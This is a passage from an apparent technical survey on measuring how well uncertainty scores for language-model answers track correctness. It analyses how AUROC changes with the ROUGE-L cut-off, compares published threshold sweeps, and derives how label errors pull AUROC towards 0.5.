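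Walz and colleagues replace CPA with the coefficient of monotone association (CMA), which measures distance by average rank. In the example, the distance from the best imperfect answer to the tied group is then 45.5 places instead of one step, and the cut-off between perfect and imperfect answers gets 91% of the weight. CMA and CPA are equal when there are no ties, and both reduce to AUROC when the correctness score is binary. CMA seems the better choice for benchmarks with short references, because they produce many ties.

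When a cut-off has a practical meaning, the AUROC there may be more useful than any average across cut-offs. For instance, if a partly right answer does no harm, a low cut-off identifies the errors that matter. Gneiting and Walz suggest plotting AUROC against the cut-off in such cases.

### Movement without any change in the relationship

AUROC can change with the cut-off even if uncertainty tracks correctness equally well throughout. A standard example has confidence and correctness jointly normal with a correlation of r. Confidence then rises by the same average amount for each unit of correctness, with the same scatter everywhere. At the median cut-off,

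AUROC = 1/2 + (2/π) arcsin(r/√2),

which is 0.730 for r = 0.5. For other cut-offs, draw a correct answer with score Y₁ and an incorrect one with score Y₀. The difference in their confidence is normal, with mean r(Y₁ − Y₀) and variance 2(1 − r²), so

AUROC = E[ Φ( r(Y₁ − Y₀) / √(2(1 − r²)) ) ],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and E is the average over such pairs. For r = 0.5 the results are as follows.

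| Share labelled correct | Gap in average correctness, in standard deviations | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.60 | 0.730 |
| 30% | 1.66 | 0.737 |
| 16% | 1.81 | 0.755 |
| 10% | 1.95 | 0.771 |
| 5% | 2.17 | 0.795 |
| 1% | 2.69 | 0.845 |

The middle column shows why AUROC rises. When the cut-off is at the median, many answers on each side are close to it and hard to tell apart. When only the top 5% count as correct, most of the other answers are far below them, so the two groups are easier to tell apart. The distribution is symmetrical, so the AUROCs are the same when those shares are labelled incorrect instead of correct. A plot of AUROC across the full range of cut-offs is therefore a shallow U.

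CPA for this example is 0.741, close to the AUROC at the median. Gneiting and Walz show that, for jointly normal variables with any positive correlation, CPA exceeds the AUROC at the median by at most about 1.6%. So if the relationship is uniform in this sense, the AUROC at the median is nearly the same as the average over all cut-offs.

Geneticists use the same model for disease. In *The Genetic Interpretation of Area under the ROC Curve in Genomic Profiling*, Wray, Yang and colleagues (2010) assume that people have a disease when their "liability", a normally distributed variable, exceeds a threshold. They then calculate the maximum AUROC, which a perfect measure of genetic risk would reach. Heritability, the share of the variation in liability due to genes, corresponds to r². In their table, type 2 diabetes and bipolar disorder both have a heritability of 0.60 (on one of two estimates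 for bipolar disorder). The maximum AUROC is higher for the rarer disease, at 0.97 for bipolar disorder, which affects 0.45% of people on that estimate, and 0.94 for diabetes, which affects 3%.

Wray and colleagues also run the calculation backwards, from AUROC and prevalence to the strength of the underlying relationship. An evaluator of language models could do the same to get a benchmark for a curve. At the median cut-off the conversion is

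r = √2 · sin(π(AUROC − ½)/2).

If the uncertainty score and answer quality are jointly normal, an AUROC of 0.80 at a cut-off that half the answers pass implies a correlation of 0.64 between them. That correlation predicts an AUROC of about 0.87 at a cut-off that only 5% of the answers pass. A measured value of 0.87 is therefore no evidence that the score works better for excellent answers. A measured value of 0.70 would mean that the score is worse at picking out excellent answers than the joint normal model predicts.

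For this comparison to work, the two sets of ranks must be related as they are in the normal model. The scores themselves don't have to be normally distributed, because stretching either scale without changing the order of the scores leaves the results unchanged. Large groups of tied correctness scores make the comparison invalid, because stretching can't separate them.

Other relationships give quite different curves. Suppose an uncertainty score identifies the worst 20% of answers perfectly but is random otherwise. If q is the share labelled incorrect, and q is at least 20%, then

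AUROC = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2/q.

AUROC is 1 when exactly the worst 20% of answers are labelled incorrect, 0.75 when 40% are, and 0.625 when 80% are. It falls because a stricter cut-off adds answers to the incorrect group that the score can't distinguish from the correct ones. It never falls below 0.6, since even the strictest cut-off keeps the worst 20% in the incorrect group.

### When most scores are 0 or 1

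How far AUROC can move also depends on how many answers have scores between the cut-offs. Suppose 480 of 1,000 answers score 0, 500 score 1, and 20 score something in between. Moving τ from just above 0 to 1 changes at most 20 labels, and about 96% of the pairs stay the same, so AUROC can't change by more than 0.04 for any uncertainty score. The stable curve would show only that the correctness function rarely gives intermediate scores.

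If the scores of 0 and 1 agree with human judgement, this stability isn't a fault in the evaluation, and the choice of τ hardly matters. But the stability comes from the correctness function, so it doesn't make the uncertainty score more trustworthy.

Word-overlap scores also have gaps. With a one-word reference, no ROUGE-L F1 falls between 0.667 and 1, so every cut-off in that gap gives the same labels for those questions. A plot with τ on the horizontal axis will have a flat stretch there, followed by a jump where a whole group of answers changes label. Plotting AUROC against the share of answers labelled correct removes the flat stretches. If τ stays on the axis, the share should at least appear beside it.

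### How to read a curve of AUROC against the cut-off

An evaluator should report the curve with the number of correct and incorrect answers at each cut-off and a measure of sampling error. To estimate that error, the evaluator can resample the answers with their graded scores, relabel them at every cut-off and recompute the whole curve each time. Nearby points on the curve are calculated from nearly the same pairs of answers, so their errors are correlated. A smooth slope near either end can therefore be noise. In the normal example, with 1,000 answers, only ten are in the top 1%, and the AUROC of 0.845 would have a standard error between 0.05 and 0.06.

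A flat curve is informative only if the labels of many answers change as the cut-off moves. If the share labelled correct drops from 80% to 30% while AUROC stays near 0.8, the score's ability to rank answers doesn't depend much on the cut-off within that range. The score could still be tracking something other than truth. For example, if the correctness function is biased towards short answers at every cut-off, an uncertainty score that rises with length can have a high, flat curve.

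Uncertainty and correctness can be related even if AUROC stays at 0.5 as the cut-off moves. Walz and colleagues construct a case in which two variables clearly depend on each other but AUROC is exactly 0.5 at every cut-off. For a language model, this would mean that the best answers all have middling uncertainty, while the worst are spread evenly from very confident to very doubtful. Very low and very high uncertainty would then both suggest a worse answer, but AUROC would miss this because it only measures whether higher uncertainty goes with worse answers.

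The normal example predicts that AUROC is lowest when the cut-off is near the median and rises gently towards either end. A curve of this shape supports a steady relationship between uncertainty and correctness, and gives no reason to prefer the cut-off with the highest AUROC. A study's range of τ often covers only one side of this U-shaped curve. If 50% of the answers pass at the lowest cut-off and 5% at the highest, a correlation of 0.5 makes AUROC rise from 0.73 to 0.795. Readers could easily mistake this rise for a score that improves under stricter checking.

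*Semantic Density* (2024) reports that, as the ROUGE-L cut-off rises, AUROC generally increases for its own uncertainty score and decreases for most others. The paper suggests that its advantage might grow further with better correctness checking. The increase in its own AUROC is weak support for this, since a uniform relationship could produce it and a higher ROUGE-L cut-off is not a more accurate check. A uniform relationship has a harder time explaining why AUROC rises for one score and falls for others, because all the scores are evaluated against the same labels.

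A fall in AUROC towards 0.5 as τ rises suggests that the uncertainty score finds bad answers but can't tell excellent ones from acceptable ones. In the example with the worst 20%, AUROC falls for this reason, but never below 0.6. AUROC stays above 0.5 if a score still identifies a sizeable group of failures and ranks the rest at random. If AUROC falls all the way to 0.5, mistakes elsewhere in the ranking are cancelling out that success, as when U places C and D ahead of A and B.

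Wording can cause the same kind of fall. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are true, and an uncertainty score separates true from false with an AUROC of 0.85. A strict ROUGE-L cut-off accepts only 10% of all the answers, namely true ones that happen to be very short, and brevity has nothing to do with uncertainty. The incorrect group now contains the 40% that are false and another 50% that are true but wordy. AUROC becomes

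(40/90) × 0.85 + (50/90) × 0.5 = 0.66.

The score detects false answers as well as it did before. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) points out that a measured AUROC depends on the quality of the uncertainty score and on the bias and variance of the correctness labels. This bias and variance can both change with τ. Checking a sample of answers by hand at each end of the curve would show whether the labels have become worse or the task has become harder.

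If two uncertainty scores have crossing curves, their ranking depends on τ. Huang and colleagues found this on TriviaQA, where NLL looked worse than the other scores at cut-offs below 0.2 and better than all of them above 0.8. This may happen because two scores have different strengths, as U and V do. If so, neither is better overall, and the choice should depend on which errors matter to the user.

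With ROUGE-L, answer length is a plausible alternative explanation for the crossing. High cut-offs mark long answers as incorrect, and NLL tends to be higher for long answers, so NLL can gain an advantage there without detecting more false answers. An easy way to check is to plot the AUROC of answer length alone, which Santilli and colleagues include as an uncertainty score in their experiments. If it also rises at high cut-offs, the crossing is probably due in part to how ROUGE-L labels the answers.

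Sampling error can also make curves cross, especially near the lowest and highest cut-offs, where there are few correct or few incorrect answers. The paired bootstrap can check for this if the difference between the two AUROCs is computed at every cut-off. If the difference is clearly positive in one range and clearly negative in another, the crossing is real for those answers and labels. If the bootstrap interval for the difference includes zero everywhere on one side of the crossing, the data don't establish that the ranking reverses.

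If the curves don't cross, one uncertainty score ranks the answers better at every cut-off tested. If the test includes every cut-off that changes the labels, that score must also have the higher CPA. The comparison then no longer depends on τ, but it still depends on the correctness function.

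## Experiments that vary the cut-off

Several papers have recomputed AUROC on the same answers at more than one cut-off, and their findings seem at first to conflict. Kuhn and colleagues called their results "relatively insensitive" to how they judged correctness. Huang and colleagues found that an uncertainty score that ranked worst at low cut-offs ranked best at high ones. Most of the other evidence comes from papers that propose a new score and vary the cut-off as a robustness check. Duan and colleagues, *Semantic Density* and *Word-Sequence Entropy* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) all include such a check, the last of them on medical questions.

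| Paper | Models (release) | Data | Correctness function | Cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | OPT-30B (2022) | CoQA, TriviaQA | ROUGE-L, ROUGE-1 | 0.3, 0.5, exact match |
| Duan and colleagues | OPT (2022), LLaMA (2023) | CoQA, TriviaQA | ROUGE-L, sentence similarity | 0.3 and 0.5 in tables, more in a plot |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-2-7B-chat (2023) | TriviaQA, Meadow | mainly ROUGE-L | from below 0.2 to above 0.8 |
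| *Semantic Density* | Llama 2 and 3, Mistral, Mixtral (2023–24) | four question-answering sets | ROUGE-L | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023) | COVID-QA | ROUGE-L, sentence similarity | from 0.1 upwards for similarity |

All of these models are several generations old. Current models make fewer mistakes on the same questions and tend to write longer answers by default, so the effects may be larger or smaller for them.

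### Small changes on TriviaQA, larger ones on CoQA

Kuhn and colleagues compared semantic entropy with length-normalised entropy, which averages the length-normalised NLL over the sampled answers. Their strictest criterion for correctness was an exact match with the reference answer.

| Dataset | Criterion | Labelled correct | Semantic entropy | Length-normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | ROUGE-L above 0.3 | 50.6% | 0.828 | 0.802 |
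| | ROUGE-L above 0.5 | 45.6% | 0.835 | 0.810 |
| | ROUGE-1 above 0.5 | 45.7% | 0.835 | 0.810 |
| | exact match | 39.4% | 0.828 | 0.808 |
| CoQA | ROUGE-L above 0.3 | 82.4% | 0.767 | 0.753 |
| | ROUGE-L above 0.5 | 76.6% | 0.738 | 0.729 |
| | ROUGE-1 above 0.5 | 76.8% | 0.740 | 0.731 |
| | exact match | 64.6% | 0.675 | 0.673 |

On TriviaQA, the correctness criterion makes little difference. Moving from a cut-off of 0.3 to exact matching changes 11% of the answers from correct to incorrect, but semantic entropy has the same AUROC under both criteria. Its AUROC is at least 0.020 higher than the competing method's under every criterion tested.

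On CoQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy falls by 0.029 when the cut-off rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and by 0.092 when exact matching replaces the 0.3 cut-off. Kuhn and colleagues treat exact matching as an exception because CoQA answers vary so much in form that the criterion is too demanding. Semantic entropy's lead over length-normalised entropy also shrinks, from 0.014 at 0.3 to 0.002 at exact matching. If the two AUROC estimates have a correlation of 0.9, which is a guess, that lead is about four standard errors at 0.3 and less than one at exact matching. "Insensitive" therefore describes the order of the two scores, which never changes, but not the size of the advantage.

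According to the published figures, exact matching relabels 17.8% of the CoQA answers as incorrect. Pairs of an exact match and a relabelled answer make up half of all the pairs under the new criterion. The two AUROCs imply that semantic entropy ordered at most 65% of these new pairs correctly, and probably fewer, because the 65% assumes that it perfectly separated the relabelled answers from those that were already incorrect. This result would be expected if many of the relabelled answers were right but worded differently from the reference, since semantic entropy is designed to ignore wording and so has little basis for predicting an exact match.

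Duan and colleagues ran a near-replication. They tested semantic entropy on CoQA with the same OPT-30B model, but took five samples per question instead of ten and judged a greedily decoded answer. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell by 0.025, from 0.751 at a cut-off of 0.3 to 0.726 at 0.5, compared with a fall of 0.029 in the original.

### Reversals with GPT-3.5

Huang and colleagues compared six scores on the 11,322 questions in the TriviaQA validation set: NLL, semantic entropy, the three similarity-graph scores and stated confidence. NLL ranked last when τ was below 0.2 and first when τ was above 0.8. They find this change especially worrying because there seems to be no principled way to choose τ.

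Some of the answers they print show how this can happen. The ROUGE-L scores below can be calculated from the texts. ROUGE-L recall and F1 are equal here because each answer is as long as its reference. The last two columns give the percentage of answers with the same or lower uncertainty.

| Reference | GPT-3.5's answer | ROUGE-L | NLL | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a football match | A soccer match | 0.667 | 71% | 54% |
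| c and f | B and F | 0.667 | 69% | 90% |
| nots county | Notts County | 0.5 | 79% | 84% |

All three answers count as correct at a cut-off of 0.2 and as incorrect at 0.8. NLL puts all three in the most uncertain third of the answers, so they lower its AUROC at the low cut-off and raise it at the high one. Yet only "B and F", an answer about musical notes, is false. "A soccer match" is a paraphrase, and the reference for "Notts County" contains a spelling mistake. NLL gets credit at 0.8 for being unsure about two true answers. Three examples can't show how often this happens, but they do show that a rise in NLL's AUROC need not mean that it catches more false answers. (Length may matter too, although under the definition of ROUGE in Huang and colleagues' appendix, which divides the overlap by the length of the reference, extra words would cost an answer nothing.)

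The cut-off, τ, matters even more on Meadow, where GPT-3.5 generates a title for a COVID-19 paper from its abstract. ROUGE-L measures how closely that title matches the real one. Most scores on TriviaQA are near 0 or 1, but many on Meadow lie in between, and Huang and colleagues found that this made the AUROCs depend heavily on τ.

Correctness labels are hard to interpret on Meadow. A title can share only a third of its words with the original and be just as good, so no cut-off separates right from wrong as one might for an answer like "Paris". Meadow also has only 1,000 items, so its standard errors are more than three times those for TriviaQA at the same split between correct and incorrect. Some of the variation near the ends of the cut-off range could therefore be noise.

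Huang and colleagues repeated the exercise with two other metrics and report that the cut-off causes inconsistent results for these too. The area under the accuracy–rejection curve (AUARC) averages the accuracy of the remaining answers as a system rejects more of the uncertain ones. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) summarises the share of accepted answers that are correct as the system accepts more of the correct ones. They also tried two more correctness functions, sentence-embedding similarity and METEOR (a word-matching score from machine translation), and two other model setups, GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5 and Llama-2-7B-chat.

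AUARC and AUPRC results are harder to interpret, because both metrics depend directly on the share of answers labelled correct. A random score has an expected AUARC equal to the model's accuracy. On Kuhn and colleagues' CoQA answers, its AUARC would drop from 0.82 to 0.65 when exact matching replaced the 0.3 cut-off, while its AUROC would stay at 0.5. AUARC can therefore fall as τ rises even when a score is no worse at separating correct from incorrect answers. Only a change in the order of the scores suggests that the comparison between them depends on τ.

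### Sweeps in papers that propose a score

Duan and colleagues proposed SAR ("shifting attention to relevance"), an entropy score that gives more weight to the tokens that carry the meaning and to answers that resemble the other samples. They varied the cut-off for both ROUGE-L and sentence similarity, and report that stricter cut-offs affect every score but that SAR still performs best in most cases.

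| OPT model | Semantic entropy at 0.3 | at 0.5 | SAR at 0.3 | at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7B | 0.712 | 0.699 | 0.742 | 0.735 |
| 6.7B | 0.741 | 0.717 | 0.768 | 0.750 |
| 13B | 0.751 | 0.725 | 0.773 | 0.753 |
| 30B | 0.751 | 0.726 | 0.767 | 0.748 |

For every model, AUROC falls for both scores, but it falls less for SAR, whose lead grows by 0.006. The cut-off of 0.5 used for the main results therefore favours SAR slightly on this dataset, but it wouldn't change which score has the higher AUROC.

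The order of SAR's two components is less stable. TokenSAR reweights only the tokens and corrects for length, while SentSAR adjusts the probabilities of whole answers and doesn't correct for length. With OPT-30B on CoQA, raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers TokenSAR's AUROC from 0.746 to 0.723 and raises SentSAR's from 0.698 to 0.723, so TokenSAR loses its lead even though the answers are the same. Duan and colleagues don't comment on this, since their interest is in the combined score.

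SAR doesn't always have the highest AUROC at a cut-off of 0.3 either. For LLaMA-13B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.758 and SAR has 0.716. That gap of 0.042 is larger than any of SAR's seven leads over semantic entropy in the same table.

*Semantic Density* tests the widest range of cut-offs, from 0.1 to 1.0, and compares its score with six others. Its score measures how close an answer is in meaning to the other probable answers. The paper reports that this score "consistently outperforms other methods" across the range, although at a cut-off of 0.3 it is best in 26 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. Deg has a higher AUROC in the other two, with 0.795 against 0.738 for Llama-3-8B on CoQA and 0.691 against 0.676 for Llama-2-70B on Natural Questions.

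Wang and colleagues adapted SAR for medical questions by weighting whole words instead of tokens. They varied the cut-off on questions about COVID-19, with ten sampled answers per question. They report that their score generally outperforms five baselines as the correctness criterion gets stricter. Its highest AUROC was 0.73 with ROUGE-L and 0.88 with sentence similarity.

In their sweep, every answer counted as correct at a similarity cut-off of 0.1, so AUROC was undefined and they left that point out. For the same model and dataset, they report that 27.6% of answers pass at a cut-off of 0.5 and 10.6% at 0.7. Their published accuracies for this dataset are all multiples of 1/377, which suggests 377 test questions and only 40 correct answers at 0.7. An AUROC of 0.80 would then have a standard error of about 0.03, which would make most of the differences between the scores hard to distinguish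 from noise.

The opposite problem occurs in their main experiments, which cover seven models and five medical datasets. They exclude any combination of model and dataset in which no answer reaches a ROUGE-L score of 0.5, and their table for that criterion has results for only 30 of the 35 combinations. Some of the remaining results look suspicious. For WizardLM-7B on MedQuAD, a set of consumer health questions with long reference answers, their score has an AUROC of 0.600 when they label answers by sentence similarity and 0.956 when they use ROUGE-L. The AUROC of a baseline called lexical similarity falls from 0.587 to 0.233. Probably only a handful of answers pass the ROUGE-L test, in which case both ROUGE-L figures depend on how each method ranks those few answers.

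In *Probabilities Are All You Need*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) label answers correct if their ROUGE-L F1 exceeds 0.3, and vary this cut-off to check robustness. Their uncertainty score approximates entropy from the most probable answers, discarding those below a minimum probability. They choose this minimum separately for each model and dataset, using about 100 validation questions. If they label the validation answers with the 0.3 cut-off, the score is tuned to 0.3. Keeping the minimum fixed as the cut-off varies then tests the score as published. Choosing it again at each cut-off adjusts this score but not the ones it is compared with. The two approaches could give different results, so researchers who tune a score should report which one they used.

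### Why the findings differ

Papers that propose a new score mostly report that it stays ahead of the others as the cut-off changes, while Huang and colleagues report that the order of existing scores changes. Both can be true, because a new score can rank first at every cut-off while the scores below it change places. *Semantic Density* reports results close to this case. As the cut-off rises, the AUROC of its own score generally rises and the AUROCs of most, but not all, rival scores fall, so the order of some rivals may well change.

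Still, the winner does change in Huang and colleagues' experiment, and the question is why it so rarely does in the others.

The number of cut-offs tested explains only part of the difference between these results. Kuhn and colleagues tested no cut-off below 0.3, so they couldn't have seen a reversal that depends on cut-offs below 0.2. But they also tested exact matching, which is stricter than any cut-off at which NLL had the highest AUROC. *Semantic Density* covers nearly the whole range of cut-offs and reports no change in which method ranks first.

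**The choice of rival scores** looks more important. NLL moved from last to first, but none of the four method papers in the table above compares its score with the plain NLL of the judged answer. They include length-normalised likelihoods or entropies averaged over several samples, which can behave differently. Kuhn and colleagues' sweep includes only one rival score, which is corrected for length. Nguyen and colleagues do include NLL. At a cut-off of 0.3, it beats semantic entropy for all five of their models on both TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions, and with Falcon-40B it ties with their own score on both datasets. SentSAR's gain on TokenSAR between cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.5 fits the same pattern, since SentSAR, like NLL, has no length correction.

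A comparison can also include a rival method that performs poorly. On TriviaQA, at a cut-off of 0.3, semantic density's AUROC is 0.14 to 0.20 higher than semantic entropy's. The largest change in Kuhn and colleagues' sweep was 0.09, so moving the cut-off was unlikely to close that gap. But semantic entropy does much worse here than in other experiments on TriviaQA. Its AUROC is between 0.66 and 0.69 for all seven models, compared with 0.83 in Kuhn and colleagues' experiment and 0.81 for LLaMA-7B in Duan and colleagues'.

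Two features of the set-up in *Semantic Density* probably contribute to its score's lead over semantic entropy. The paper samples answers with diverse beam search, which looks for answers that differ from one another, whereas semantic entropy needs samples that reflect how often the model would give each answer. Kuhn and colleagues had found that a form of beam search lowered semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.758 to 0.735. *Semantic Density* also judges up to ten different answers to each question, and only the new score can tell them apart. That is an advantage if a system has to choose among answers, but it would show up at any cut-off, so winning at all of them adds little evidence beyond winning at one.

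Some comparisons are closer. Length-normalised likelihood and semantic density both score individual answers, and both have an AUROC of 0.828 for Llama-3-70B on TriviaQA at a cut-off of 0.3. Varying the cut-off is a harder test for a pair this close, because a small change could decide which method ranks higher.

Selective reporting is possible, but there is little sign that authors hid bad results. Kuhn and colleagues printed the row in which their advantage almost disappears, and Duan and colleagues printed the table in which SAR loses by 0.042. Duan and colleagues also use qualifiers such as "most cases" and "generally", as do Wang and colleagues. The choice of where to vary the cut-off could introduce a subtler selection. Wang and colleagues varied it for one model on one of their five datasets, the one on which their score does best, with an average AUROC of 0.71 against 0.55 to 0.65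 on the other four. They may have had a good reason, but the result is weak evidence about the remaining 34 combinations of model and dataset. Authors can also have an incentive to report reversals. Huang and colleagues propose a measure that needs no cut-off, so reversals help their case, and they chose GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA as the case study for their main argument.

The dataset affects how far AUROC moves when the cut-off changes. With the same model and the same two scores, AUROC stays nearly flat on TriviaQA but falls steeply on CoQA. The dataset alone can't explain the reversal, though, since Huang and colleagues found it on TriviaQA, the flatter of the two. They also used a different model, a different prompt and mostly different scores.

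The original finding of insensitivity to the cut-off seems best explained by the absence of NLL from the comparison, and next best by semantic entropy's large margins over weak baselines. Kuhn and colleagues released their code, so this would be easy to test by regenerating the answers, adding NLL and sweeping τ from 0.1 to 1. If NLL overtakes semantic entropy at high cut-offs there too, the original finding was due to the choice of methods compared. If it doesn't, the reversal probably depends on how GPT-3.5 answers.

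### What the sweeps show about confidence and accuracy

In Kuhn and colleagues' tables, both entropies have AUROCs well above 0.5 under every criterion. Answers with lower uncertainty tend to agree better with the reference, whether agreement means sharing a few words or matching exactly. This is good evidence of a relationship that doesn't depend on one choice of τ, but the strength of that relationship is much less certain. On CoQA, the same uncertainty scores for the same answers look fairly informative at a cut-off of 0.3 and rather weak under exact matching.

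Which of these AUROC figures is more accurate depends on which cut-off labels the answers more accurately, and varying the cut-off alone can't show that. When the cut-off rises from 0.3 to 0.5, about 465 of OPT-30B's answers on CoQA change from correct to incorrect. If most of them are actually false, 0.3 is too lenient and the lower AUROC, at 0.5, is the better estimate. If most are true, 0.5 is too strict and the lower AUROC partly reflects errors in the labels.

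Kuhn and colleagues checked 200 answers by hand, but only against the labels at a cut-off of 0.3, which agreed with human judgement for 96% of the answers on TriviaQA and 89% on CoQA. Raising the cut-off to 0.5 changes 5.8% of the CoQA labels, so agreement at 0.5 could be anywhere from about 83%, if every change is a mistake, to 95%, if every change is a correction. The AUROC of 0.738 is consistent with both extremes.

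Huang and colleagues had no human labels either, which they attribute to a limited budget. Their curves prove that the choice of τ can reverse the ranking of NLL and semantic entropy, but they don't show which is better at detecting false answers, because the labels might be worse at either end of the range of τ. *Semantic Density* and the sweep by Wang and colleagues also rely on automatic correctness scores throughout, so an uncertainty score that stays ahead at every cut-off has only been shown to predict similarity to the reference.

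Human labelling need not be expensive, because the answers stay the same throughout a sweep and one set of human labels serves for every cut-off. To compare two cut-offs, an evaluator needs to check only the answers marked correct at one and incorrect at the other. For 0.3 and 0.5 on CoQA, that means reading about 465 of 8,000 answers, or a random sample of those 465.

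## How wrong labels distort AUROC

Some labels will be wrong whichever cut-off an evaluator picks. ROUGE-L can reject a correct paraphrase and accept an answer that matches the reference except for naming the wrong ocean, and LLM judges make mistakes too. The AUROC computed from these labels (the measured AUROC) therefore differs from the AUROC that error-free labels would give (the true AUROC). The size of the gap depends on how many labels are wrong, and its direction depends on whether the errors are related to the uncertainty score.

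### Errors unrelated to the uncertainty score

Let a be the share of answers labelled correct that are really incorrect, and b the share of answers labelled incorrect that are really correct. Suppose the labelling errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, so that truly correct answers labelled incorrect are no more or less uncertain than those labelled correct, and the same holds for truly incorrect answers.

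AUROC compares a random answer labelled correct with a random answer labelled incorrect. Either or both labels may be wrong, so there are four kinds of pair. A is the true AUROC, and the fourth column uses a = 0.1 and b = 0.3.

| Answer labelled correct is really | Answer labelled incorrect is really | Share of pairs | Example | Chance of counting as properly ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | incorrect | (1 − a)(1 − b) | 0.63 | A |
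| correct | correct | (1 − a)b | 0.27 | ½ |
| incorrect | incorrect | a(1 − b) | 0.07 | ½ |
| incorrect | correct | ab | 0.03 | 1 − A |

When both answers are really correct, or both really incorrect, the score has nothing to separate and the order is a coin toss. When both labels are wrong, the pair counts as properly ordered only if the score got it wrong. Multiplying the last column by the shares and adding up gives

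measured AUROC = (1 − a − b) × true AUROC + (a + b)/2.

With a true AUROC of 0.80, the example gives 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.2 = 0.68. The formula is easier to read after subtracting one half from both sides:

measured AUROC − ½ = (1 − a − b)(true AUROC − ½).

Label errors pull the AUROC of every uncertainty score towards 0.5 by the same factor. If a + b is below 1, the score with the higher true AUROC therefore has the higher measured AUROC in expectation. At a + b = 1 the labels carry no information, and above 1 they reverse the ranking. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues proved the formula for binary classification in general, counting ties as half, in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015). They were interested in training, where the formula means that a model can be trained to maximise AUROC on corrupted labels even if a and b are unknown.

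Even when the shrinkage preserves the ranking of the scores, it makes differences between them harder to detect. In the example, a true AUROC difference of 0.03 between two scores becomes 0.018, while the sampling error stays about the same. Detecting the difference then takes roughly 2.8 times as many answers, since 1/0.6² ≈ 2.8.

Santilli and colleagues call the measured AUROC in this case "noisy but unbiased". Their own appendix contradicts this, since it derives the same result from the same four kinds of pair and describes the outcome as biased toward 0.5. "Unbiased" is a fair description of the ranking of methods but not of the AUROC values. In the example, a million answers would still give 0.68. (The appendix also uses "TPR", the true positive rate, for 1 − a. That name usually means the share of truly correct answers that the function accepts, which is a different number.)

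### Why rare errors are hard to measure

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* gives a simpler formula for random label noise:

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p,

where p is the probability that the noise flips a label. This is the general formula with a and b both equal to p. But a flip probability is a share of the truly correct or truly incorrect answers, whereas a and b are shares of the labelled groups. With equal flip probabilities, all of these match only if half of the answers are truly correct. The paper's appendix does mention a "class balance assumption", but the main text presents the formula without it.

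Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are truly correct and the noise flips 10% of the labels. Ninety correct answers are then labelled incorrect, and ten incorrect answers are labelled correct. The group labelled incorrect now has 180 answers, half of them truly correct, so b is 0.5, while a is only 10/820, or about 0.01. A true AUROC of 0.80 becomes about 0.65, whereas the balanced formula would give 0.74.

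Menon and colleagues give the general conversion. Let π be the share of answers that are truly correct, r₁ the chance that the correctness function rejects a correct answer, and r₀ the chance that it accepts an incorrect one. The share labelled correct is m = π(1 − r₁) + (1 − π)r₀, and

a = (1 − π)r₀ / m,  b = πr₁ / (1 − m).

The next table applies this to a true AUROC of 0.80, with 10% of labels flipped in each direction.

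| Truly correct | a | b | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.740 |
| 70% | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.725 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.646 |
| 95% | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.595 |
| 98% | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.546 |

High accuracies like these are common. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, the four instruction-tuned models tested on SQuAD answered 92% to 96% of the questions correctly. If two models both have a true AUROC of 0.80 and are subject to the same labelling errors, one that is right 95% of the time can look much worse at recognising its own mistakes than one that is right 70% of the time. The guarantee about rankings applies to different scores on the same labelled answers, but not to different models.

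When most answers are correct, rejecting correct answers causes nearly all of the distortion in AUROC. If 90% of answers are correct and the function rejects 10% of those but accepts no incorrect ones, the measured AUROC is 0.66. If it instead accepts 10% of the incorrect answers and rejects no correct ones, the measured AUROC is 0.797.

An evaluator who knows a and b can undo the shrinkage:

true AUROC = ½ + (measured AUROC − ½) / (1 − a − b).

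To estimate a and b, the evaluator can check a sample from each labelled group by hand. Overall agreement with human judgement isn't enough, because the correction depends on how the errors are split between the two groups. Kuhn and colleagues' labels for CoQA agreed with their own judgement on 89% of the answers they checked. The labels counted 82.4% of all answers as correct, and semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.767. If every error was a wrongly accepted answer, a is 0.13 and the corrected AUROC is 0.81. If the errors were half of each kind, a is 0.07, b is 0.31 and the corrected AUROC is 0.93. On TriviaQA, where agreement was 96% and about half of the answers counted as correct, correcting for an even split of errors raises the AUROC only from 0.83 to 0.86. The correction also multiplies sampling error by 1/(1 − a − b), and it is valid only if the errors are unrelated to the uncertainty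 score.

### Errors on borderline answers

That is a strong condition, because labelling errors tend to cluster on hard cases. For example, judges will disagree more about an answer that gives the right year but the wrong month than about one that names the wrong country.

Clustering of this kind doesn't always mislead. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, studied errors that are most frequent for items about equally likely to be positive or negative, and rarer towards either extreme. They consider this a reasonable model of human annotation. Under some further conditions on the error rates, items more likely to be truly positive are still more likely to be labelled positive, so the ranking that maximises AUROC on the corrupted labels also maximises it on clean ones.

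Their theorem is about the best possible ranking, but evaluators usually compare imperfect ones. Take four equally large groups of answers, with an 80%, 65%, 35% and 20% chance of being correct. Suppose the labels are right in the first and last groups but flipped 40% of the time in the middle two. The shares labelled correct are then 80%, 53%, 47% and 20%, so the groups stay in the same order.

| Groups, most confident first | True AUROC | Measured AUROC |
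|---|---|---|
| 80%, 65%, 35%, 20% | 0.763 | 0.733 |
| 65%, 80%, 35%, 20% | 0.725 | 0.665 |
| 80%, 35%, 65%, 20% | 0.688 | 0.718 |

The best ranking still has the highest AUROC, consistent with the theorem, but the other two rankings swap places. The label errors make the middle groups look almost alike, so a score loses little AUROC for mixing those groups up.

### When the errors follow the score

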